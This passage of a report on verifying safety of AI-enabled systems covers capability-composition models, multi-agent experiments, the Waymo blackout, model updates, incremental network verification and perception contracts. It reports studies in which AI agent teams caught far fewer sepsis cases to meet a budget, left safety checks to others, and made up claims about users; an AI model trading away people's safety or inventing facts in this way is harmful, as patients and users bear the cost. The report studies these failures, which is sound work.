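The hard part is writing the list. If nobody has recorded that access to medical records and outside email together make a leak possible, the algorithm will report that the team is safe. A developer may be able to list what a few tools with fixed functions can do together, but a complete list is probably impossible for agents that write and run their own programs.

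The model also treats capabilities as permanent, so it flags a possible leak even if the company always withdraws email access before anyone opens the records. This error is at least on the side of caution. A more serious limitation is that every subset of a safe set counts as safe, so adding a capability can never make a system safer. The model therefore cannot represent parts that prevent harm, such as Volvo's emergency brake. Uber made its test car more dangerous by switching that brake off.

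Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One is that new capabilities bring diminishing returns, but in the three-capability example, adding u₁ or u₂ alone gains one capability, while adding both gains three. The other is that deciding whether an unsafe set is minimal (removing any one member would make it safe) is coNP-complete, and so probably intractable. But the closure algorithm decides this quickly by checking the whole set, then rechecking it with each member removed in turn. Neither mistake affects the counterexample, which anyone can verify by hand.

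### Teams of agents that share a goal

In Spera's model, an agent has the same capabilities in a team as it has alone, but real AI agents may behave differently in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that used the same AI model. In each team, a manager divided a programming task into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders.

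The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

The researchers made these goals impossible to meet together, so the experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost per patient is 500 + 35n dollars, so the budget allows only 14 treatments. Even a perfect program would miss half of the sepsis cases within that budget. To catch 95% of them, it must treat at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445.

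Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for the other two. On another task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The gap between teams and single agents on that task was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. Engineers therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of the model alone, or even from the same model's results in a team on another task.

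In these tasks, a lower safety score also means a higher business score, so the teams struck a different balance between the two rather than simply doing worse work. But an engineer who tested the model alone and approved its choices would have approved a balance that the teams did not keep.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the change to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem for someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models, read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. On average across the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for a single agent than for a team. Controlling statistically for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points.

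This explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that read the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The coders often acted reasonably given their roles. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. A coder that finishes its module and leaves the rest alone may have done its job correctly, but nobody is assigned to check whether the finished program lets patients die.

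Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any module. Teams that did both caught about 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams. On the news task, these teams came close to matching the single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

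### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users and have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and compared a coordinator (a single agent that served everyone) with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

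In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could not. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Larger teams were also less active. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could message each other, 66% did something in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen.

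Another setting shows how a failure can arise between agents. Groups of users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it. But the message was in that agent's context in only 47–67% of those runs, because agents could check out before messages sent to them reached their context.

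The researchers then repeated runs that had failed, but blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% in repeats without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. The models were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from changing how the agents were connected.

Some of the failures came from agents that were themselves at fault. In the same setting, Claude Opus 5 judged the runs of both its own teams and Sonnet 5's, and found at least one made-up claim about a person in more than half of them. Separate agents do not always do worse than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Without those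 instructions, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when their agents could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%).

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that separates individual behaviour from group results more cleanly. Groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between services. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number in their input, and in the other they received different numbers. Over all 24 groups, both conditions used the same collection of numbers and prompts. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but groups whose members received different numbers wasted markedly less capacity.

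A simpler case shows why this is possible. Two people each toss a coin to choose between two taxis with one free seat each. If they use separate coins, they choose the same taxi half the time. If they share one coin toss, they always choose the same taxi and one person is left behind. Each person chooses each taxi half the time in both cases, so no statistic about one person's choices can distinguish the two cases.

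### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis from one company are in a similar position, because they run the same software and tend to react to an event in the same way. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

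In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a spike and created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

Waiting times can rise sharply once requests exceed what the assistants can handle. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 400 cars each ask for help after 20 minutes of driving, about 20 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If a blackout makes each car ask four times as often, after every 5 minutes of driving, the assistants cannot keep up. Each car then gets an answer only once every 10 minutes on average, so it spends about 5 minutes driving and 5 minutes stationary, which is about ten times as long as a request took before.

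Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., when the number of requests rose well above normal, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Not all of these were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

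The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

Requesting help when unsure is sensible behaviour for a single car, and on a normal day the answer comes promptly. But each car's safe behaviour depended on a prompt answer, which depended on how many other cars were requesting help. Testing one car at a time could not have revealed this problem, but an analysis that included the assistants could have. They can promise quick answers only while the total number of requests stays below some limit, which no individual car can ensure.

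Waymo's remedies apply to the whole fleet. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

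The fleet was involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks, though the cause may have been different. The mayor asked the state to require proof that autonomous vehicle systems can handle large-scale incidents, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

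## Why frequent change invalidates the evidence

Uber rewrote parts of its software after the Tempe crash, and after the power cut Waymo began changing how its cars request confirmation, to suit a larger fleet. Such repairs are usually worth making, but each one replaces a tested system with an untested one. How much of the old evidence engineers can still rely on depends on whether they can work out what the change affects.

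### How conventional engineering handles change

Chip makers avoid most of the problem because they cannot change a circuit once they have made it, so the evidence from verifying its design stays valid. They also have a strong reason to verify the design before production, because mistakes are expensive. Intel took a $475 million charge to replace Pentium processors that divided some numbers wrongly, a fault that became public in 1994.

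Software is easy to edit, so its engineers rely on change-impact analysis, which means working out what an edit can affect and rechecking only that part. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. When the code is edited, developers follow these links to find the affected requirements and tests. They also trace which other parts use the values that the edited code computes, which parts run before or after it, and whether its timing has changed. They then verify the affected areas again and keep the evidence for the rest.

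Suppose a programmer shortens the braking car's warning chime from 0.5 s to 0.3 s. A comparison of the two versions shows one changed number. If only the chime module reads that number, and that module shares no memory or processor time with the brakes, the proof about braking still holds.

*Learning to Formulate* (2026) describes an automated form of this analysis for the design of AI hardware and software. A graph links each proof to the definitions, assumptions and earlier proofs it relies on. After a change, a program rechecks the changed items and everything that depends on them. For a five-step design that multiplies matrices, the method cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.5 times faster. It is sound only if the graph records every dependency, since a missing link could leave an invalid proof in place.

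Conventional software does not always meet that condition. Two programs may depend on each other through timing or shared memory without anyone noticing. A new compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can change those instructions throughout a program even if nobody has edited the source code. But engineers can recognize a compiler change and avoid it, for instance by using the same compiler for years.

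### Four kinds of change

Evidence about a learned component can go out of date in four ways:

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The network's weights | Developers add night-time images and train the distance network again |
| Drift | The world, while the network stays the same | A city introduces road barriers that the training images do not show |
| Provider update | A model that another company runs | A cloud provider alters the language model behind a firm's product |
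| New architecture | The network's design | Developers replace a convolutional network with a transformer |

After retraining, engineers have no readable list of changes to review. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that further training typically affects all of a language model's weights. For the distance network, comparing two versions would produce a list of millions of slightly different numbers, and nobody could tell from it that the new version is better at night and worse with cyclists. *Open issues of validating AI components* likewise notes that engineers have no code to review and that version control becomes very difficult when data replace code. The developers know which images they added, but they can't tell from the images what else the network learned or forgot.

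Changing fewer weights does not necessarily limit the effects of an update. If the developers retrain only the last layer, every image still passes through that layer, so every estimate may change. Change-impact analysis needs edits with local effects, and an edit confined to one part of a network may not have them.

Drift can happen without anyone changing the system. The distance network would still get the same results on the old test images, but those images would no longer represent the roads. Conventional software has this problem too. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up after launch because it reused navigation software that had worked as intended on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and one value became too large for the space the program allowed for it. Engineers could later find the assumption in a particular line of code, which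 is seldom possible with a network.

The usual remedy for drift is retraining. The National Academies committee recommends an "outer loop" in which developers detect novel situations, collect data about them and retrain. But each retraining produces a new network, and the old test results are not direct evidence about it.

A firm that depends on a hosted model may not know that the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each an address at which a provider offers a particular model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for large, lasting shifts. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints.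 When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

One suspected change every 14 months is a modest rate, but the researchers set a high threshold and probably missed smaller changes. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or serving software, though either can matter to a customer. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 incident in which bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure misdirected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and corrupted some outputs, although the interface customers used had not changed.

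A new architecture can make a verification tool obsolete, because the tool needs a way to bound each operation the network performs. The winning tool in the 2026 verification competition performed far worse on vision transformers, introduced in 2020, than on VGG-16, from 2014. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so this comparison does not precisely measure how long tools take to handle new architectures. Developers of a safety-critical system can also choose to keep an older design, though they cannot keep the weather or traffic from changing.

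### Why speed alone is not the explanation

The pace of machine learning does not by itself explain why evidence becomes invalid. Ordinary software often changes faster, and large websites release new code many times a day. Rapid change need not invalidate even a mathematical proof. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) describes how a computer reruns proofs about parts of an encryption library whenever programmers change the code.

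Whether evidence stays up to date depends on how long rechecking takes compared with the time until the next change. Suppose a complete check of a system takes 100 days. If a typical edit affects 1% of the system, rechecking takes about a day, and engineers can release every week with up-to-date evidence. If every retraining requires the complete check, they can release only three times a year. Rechecking therefore becomes unmanageable when changes are frequent and their effects are non-local, as is the case for many learned components.

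How long evidence takes to replace after a change also depends on its kind. If the evidence is a proof or a set of automated tests, a computer may be able to repeat all of it overnight, even after a non-local change. Failure-free driving hours take much longer to replace. Strictly, even a one-line edit to conventional software creates a new system with no hours of its own, but engineers can argue from the code that most of the old hours still count. DO-178C does not require a measured failure rate for software. It relies on requirements, reviews and tests, and a learned component's lack of a specification seriously weakens that approach. Engineers then depend more on statistical evidence, which takes the longest to renew.

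### Testing time and release intervals

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million failure-free hours, by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take 125 days to complete them. If the developers release a new version every four weeks, the fleet completes only 672,000 hours before the count starts again. Even with no failures, that is only enough to rule out failure rates above about 4.5 per million hours. To finish within four weeks, the developers would need nearly 4,500 vehicles.

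Developers sometimes have good reason to update software much faster. On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because their software mispredicted the motion of the truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. Waymo reported that it began installing a correction on 20 December and finished on 12 January. Even if all 444 recalled vehicles had tested the new software continuously for the nine days between the crashes and the start of installation, they would have covered about 96,000 hours, enough to rule out only failure rates above 31 per million hours.

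In October 2021 Tesla replaced an update to its driver-assistance software within about two days. According to the company's recall report, the update could interrupt communication between two chips, which made neural networks on one of them run inconsistently. The networks then misjudged the speed of other vehicles, and some cars braked for no reason. Both examples are urgent repairs, so they show how quickly a company can replace its software, not how often it normally does.

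A large fleet gathers evidence faster. A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate three million hours in three days. But even that fleet would need more than eight years to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and no developer leaves software unchanged for that long.

Language models change quickly too. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates to models that anyone can download. Each new version came out two to seven months after the old one, and in three cases the gap was less than 125 days. Unlike an update to a car, though, a new model doesn't necessarily replace the old one, and anyone who has downloaded the earlier version can keep using it. Testing is also easier to speed up than it is for cars, because a provider can run thousands of copies of a model at once. It takes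 longer to judge whether the answers are right and whether the test tasks resemble what customers will ask.

Engineers could save time by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and examining only the cases where their outputs differ. If the outputs almost never differ, most of the old evidence still applies, at least when the car's response does not change what its sensors pick up next. This method saves less time when an update changes more.

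### What updates do to individual answers

The best recent measurements come from language models. Sheng and Lu compared the old and new versions in five updates across four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted negative flips, questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last two columns show negative flips as a share of the old version's correct answers.

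| Update | Change in MMLU-Pro accuracy (points) | Lost on MMLU-Pro | Lost on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | 4.9% |

Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong but correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed. Its average was therefore only slightly higher, even though more than a quarter of the 3,000 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

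Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The models had to choose an option without working through the problem, and on MMLU-Pro the flips were concentrated among the old version's low-confidence answers. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost far fewer answers on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 was already right about nine times in ten, but even 2.6% is a very large change for a component that must fail less than once in a million times.

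Chance can also create flips, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Qwen3's average accuracy was 2.8 points higher, but it did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Among the questions that reliably changed in either direction, the median change was nine answers in ten, which is far too large to be due to chance.

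Cacioli reports that randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses. But these swaps keep the size of each change and shuffle only its direction. The result shows that there were no more losses than an even split between gains and losses would give, not that the losses were noise. The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 both improved overall, but Qwen3 got worse at law and Llama 3.1 got worse at physics. A firm with a legal product built on Qwen2.5 could therefore have made it worse by upgrading.

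If engineers could predict which inputs an update will break, they could retest only those, a form of change-impact analysis for learned components. Sheng and Lu tried several signals for predicting this, including the new version's confidence and the difference between the two versions' probabilities, and found that none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tested a safeguard that sends the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems.

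An update can break a system even when the model's answers are no worse. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The later version put formatting marks around its code, which a person would ignore but which cause an error when another program runs the output unedited. Chishti and colleagues present this as a change without a new version number, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two openly different versions. In either case, the next component relied on an output format that was not guaranteed.

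In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models. One model wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test the next. They suspected that the model had been changed silently, but the difference may have been chance, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They propose that firms write down what they need from a model and test each update before adopting it. That is sensible if the firm controls when it updates. If a provider changes the model without notice, the firm can only discover the change afterwards and switch to something else.

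### Reusing parts of an earlier proof

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to verify a network again after it changes. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is harder for networks than for programs. Most edits to a program affect a small part of it, while most updates to a network alter weights across one or many layers.

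Their tool, IVAN, reuses the way an earlier proof divided the problem into cases. The toy network with two neurons shows what this saves. Its estimate was 20 + 2a + 2b, and a verifier proved that it stays below 23 m by treating x above 3 and x below 3 separately. Suppose that retraining changes the network to:

a = max(0, 1.1x − 3.3)

b = max(0, 3.3 − 1.1x)

distance = 20.2 + 2.1a + 1.9b

A verifier that starts afresh first bounds the whole range from x = 2 to x = 4. It gets 24.6 m, which is over the 23 m limit, so it has to split the problem. IVAN can reuse the old split at x = 3 and begin with the two cases. The estimate is at most 20.2 + 2.1 × 1.1, or about 22.5 m, for x above 3 and at most about 22.3 m for x below 3, so the limit still holds. IVAN skips one of the three calculations, but it has to redo the other two because the old results were for different weights.

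IVAN also drops divisions that contributed little to the first proof. In one example from Ugare and colleagues, a fresh proof needs nine bounding calculations. Reusing the cases from the first proof reduces this to five, and also dropping the unhelpful divisions reduces it to three.

The researchers tested IVAN mainly on quantization, which rounds a network's weights so that it runs faster. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying the changed network from scratch on image classifiers with up to about 9,500 neurons, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. When the researchers randomly altered every weight by up to 2%, IVAN was faster on all five image classifiers they tried, but when they altered the weights by up to 10%, it was slower on four of them. This is a severe test because practical updates often change a network less evenly, but a long retraining run may well change it more.

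Sometimes the old conclusion still holds without any new calculation. The original toy proof gave a maximum of 22 m, which is 1 m below the 23 m limit. Suppose that only the last layer changes, from 20 + 2a + 2b to 20.4 + 2.5a + 1.8b. Since a is never above 1, the estimate can rise by at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 m, so it stays below the limit. Ugare and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for changes to the last layer. This approach is a promising substitute for tracing effects through code because engineers need only show that the effects are small. However, the spare margin limits how much the layer can change, and such limits are much harder to derive for all the layers together.

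*Revisiting Differential Verification* describes a related approach, proving that a new network behaves like the validated original. If the original never overestimates by more than 2.8 m and the new version never differs from it by more than 0.2 m, the new version also meets the 3 m bound. This approach suits changes that should not affect the outputs, such as removing superfluous weights to save memory. It is less suitable when developers retrain to correct mistakes, because the new network must then differ from the old one wherever the correction matters.

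Later tools have widened the range only modestly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present a tool in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* that first checks the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or quantized networks, it found violations faster than IVAN but was no faster when the property held. Both tools need the old and new networks to have the same structure. *MUC-G4* (2025) handles some structural changes caused by compression but leaves added neurons to future work.

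Reuse has limits even when the network stays the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that reuse intermediate results between many questions about one network. The benefit varied widely with the network and its training, and in some cases reuse was very unlikely to save any time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the systematic use of incremental solving for neural networks as still limited, although the technique is mature for other logical problems.

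All these savings apply to properties that a verifier can state and prove. They don't extend to the 3 m bound on real camera images, because there was no proof of that bound to reuse.

### Freezing the model

Aviation authorities simply forbid the change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed afterwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use.

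Salado and colleagues argue in *Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems* (2021) that current V&V methods assume a system's behaviour stays the same throughout its life, whereas developers build AI-enabled systems to change their behaviour by learning. They conclude that existing approaches are ineffective and that V&V needs a new paradigm.

This argument is persuasive for a system that learns while it operates. It is too strong for a network that changes only when its developers release a new version, because between releases that network is as fixed as any other program. Conventional engineering also tolerates some change. Brakes wear, so engineers specify how much wear is safe and how often to inspect them. They can do this because they know how brakes wear, but they have no comparable knowledge of how retraining will alter a network.

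If the model is frozen and released only once a year, the fleet of 1,000 vehicles could complete its 125 days of testing, and the evidence would describe the current version for the remaining 240 days. But known faults would stay in service until the next release. Under such a schedule, Waymo might have left its mistake about towed trucks uncorrected for months, or taken its cars off the road. The longer the model stays fixed, the further the world can drift from its training data, so someone still has to recheck the assumptions while the system is in use.

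Customers cannot freeze a hosted model themselves. They would have to run a model with public weights on their own machines and keep the surrounding software and hardware fixed too. Public weights alone are not enough, since Chauvin and colleagues suspected 37 changes, and 34 of them affected models with public weights on other companies' servers.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to a medical device in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment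 of their benefits and risks.

For example, a manufacturer of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from additional makes of scanner. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans and to do no worse than the old version on any make. Because the manufacturer repeats the whole test for each version, it does not have to trace how retraining changed the weights. This is practical because a computer can process a thousand stored scans quickly, whereas nobody can repeat three million hours of driving for each release.

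The approach depends on how reliable the test is. If the software makes no mistakes on 1,000 scans, the rule of three excludes only error rates above 0.3%. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tries 20 such versions on separate sets of scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the manufacturer reuses one set of scans instead, developers gradually learn which changes improve the score on those images, so the score may overstate how well the software performs on others.

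A plan of this kind also covers only the device, while the system includes the doctor who reads its output. Doctors who have used one version for a year may have learned which of its warnings to doubt, and a better version can make mistakes in places where they have stopped looking. Topcu and colleagues listed as an open question for autonomous systems when an update requires recertifying the system, its human operators, or the two together.

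## Contracts for learned components

An update would be easier to approve if engineers knew exactly what the rest of the system needed from the network, because they could test each new version against that requirement, however much its weights had changed. In the assume-guarantee rule, this requirement is the assumption A. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to find it for the braking car, but more complicated systems need a program. Several research groups have written such programs, which are the most direct attempt so far to extend compositional reasoning to learned components.

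### Computing what the network must do

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the requirement without examining the network at all. They split the system into two halves. One half contains the controller and the vehicle's motion, which engineers can model in the conventional way, and the other contains the camera and the network. The halves exchange only two things: the vehicle's true state, which affects what the camera sees, and the network's estimate of that state, which the controller reads. The method has four steps:

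1. The engineers check that the conventional half is safe when every estimate is correct. This exposes mistakes in the controller that have nothing to do with perception.
2. They let the estimates take any value, as if the network could be arbitrarily wrong. A program works out every sequence of events that could follow and marks those that violate the safety property.
3. From each violation, the program works backwards through the events that the network cannot influence, such as the vehicle's movement after a command, until it reaches an estimate. It forbids that estimate at that point.
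4. The remaining sequences of estimates form the assumption, which the program outputs as a finite-state model.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that this is the weakest assumption that guarantees the system is safe. The system is safe exactly when the camera and the network satisfy the assumption, so it never rules out a network that would have been safe. Engineers can test a network against the assumption or monitor whether it holds while the system runs.

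### A taxiing aircraft

They applied the method to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and point within 35° of the centreline's direction.

The simplest version of their model divides the taxiway into a left, middle and right third, and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight ahead, but the network places it in the left third. The controller turns right, which in this model takes the aircraft into the right third, pointing right. Only a left turn now avoids a violation, so the next estimate must be one of the three that make the controller turn left. Two of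 these are partly wrong, since one puts the aircraft in the middle third and the other has it pointing straight ahead, but they still produce the correct command. If the aircraft is instead in the right third and pointing straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

Such a requirement is far more lenient than an accuracy test. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images to measure how often it confused one state with another. The network identified the aircraft's position correctly 60.2% of the time when the aircraft was in the right third, and its heading correctly 51.6% of the time when it pointed right. If the two errors are independent, as their probability model assumes, then when the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, the network gets both correct in only 31% of cases but gives an acceptable estimate in 74%. Unacceptable estimates in the other 26%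 would still be far too many for an aircraft that relied on the network alone.

The computation remains manageable as the model becomes finer:

| Bands across the taxiway | Possible estimates | States in the conventional half | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

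A monitor cannot use the aircraft's true position, because the system relies on the network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed an assumption that refers only to the estimates. If the network outputs an estimate that the assumption forbids, the monitor halts the system. With this monitor, the modelled aircraft never violates either safety property, however wrong the network is.

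This is possible because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and each command moves it in exactly one way. The seven states of the smallest assumption are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, so the monitor can in effect work out where the aircraft is from its commands. A real aircraft can skid or drift in a crosswind, which would gradually make the monitor's estimate wrong. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion, though it no longer depends on the network.

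The monitor would also stop the aircraft often. The probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. For example, if each step had a 0.1% chance of producing a forbidden estimate, the chance of a stop within 1,000 steps would be 63%.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) automates the same kind of calculation for contracts. It derives the contract of a missing component from the contracts of the other components and the goal for the whole system. Earlier tools could do this only for statements that do not refer to time. In the paper's braking example, a car d metres from an obstacle must travel at no more than d − 1 m/s. The vehicle follows speed commands to within 0.5 m/s, so the missing supervisor may command at most d − 1.5 m/s. The calculation assumes that the measured distance is correct,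 so sensor error still has to be handled separately.

### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, use the network's errors to find a contract for it. They start from an invariant, a condition that holds at the beginning of a run and that every step preserves, such as a lane-keeping car staying inside its lane. A perception contract lists pairs of a true state and an estimate. It can include a pair only if the controller, acting on that estimate in that state, preserves the invariant.

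The error a contract allows therefore depends on where the vehicle is. A lane-keeping car can tolerate a larger error in the middle of its lane than at the edge. For the braking car, a contract could apply the 3 m limit only once the obstacle is within 27 m.

Astorga and colleagues prove that the system is safe if three conditions hold. The controller must preserve the invariant when perception is perfect, the model of the environment must cover everything the real environment can do, and every estimate must satisfy the contract. The proof is an induction over time, like the one for the circular assume-guarantee rule.

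Their program finds contracts by trial and error. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that covers all the safe pairs from a set of training images, and a solver searches for a pair that the formula allows but that breaks the invariant. If the solver finds one, the algorithm tries again. (Rounding errors sometimes made the solver return only invalid counterexamples, and the program then accepted the contract without a complete proof.)

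In the lane-keeping study, the researchers generated 24,144 simulated road images and sorted them into 40 regions by the car's position and angle. In 30 regions the car reacted safely to every image, and the program found a contract for each region. In the other ten, some reactions were unsafe. When the car was near the edge and facing away from the centre, the network often failed and the controller steered the car off the road. No contract can repair these failures, but engineers can use them to see where the network needs to improve.

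They then simulated 800 further drives of 20 s each. The contracts correctly separated safe from unsafe estimates 99.91% of the time in the 30 safe regions and 79.59% of the time in the other regions. These percentages measure how well the contracts describe dangerous errors, not how often the network makes them.

Checking a contract can also reveal a danger that a successful drive does not. In one image, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane one, so the controller did not steer back to the right as it should have. The car stayed within its invariant at low speed, but the same mistake would have broken the invariant at higher speed. An engineer who checked only the car's position during the slow drive would have approved the estimate, even though it violated the contract.

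Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can formally prove that the network satisfies its contract, because there is no mathematical description of the images. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) faces the same difficulty in automated landing, where lighting direction and lens flare affect the images as well as the aircraft's position. It therefore builds its contracts by sampling or similar means.

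### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

When engineers cannot prove that a system satisfies a contract, they can still estimate how often it does. *ScenicProver* (Vin et al., 2025, revised 2026) combines such estimates with proofs in one argument about the whole system. Engineers describe the range of driving or flying conditions in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and divide the system into components with stated inputs and outputs.

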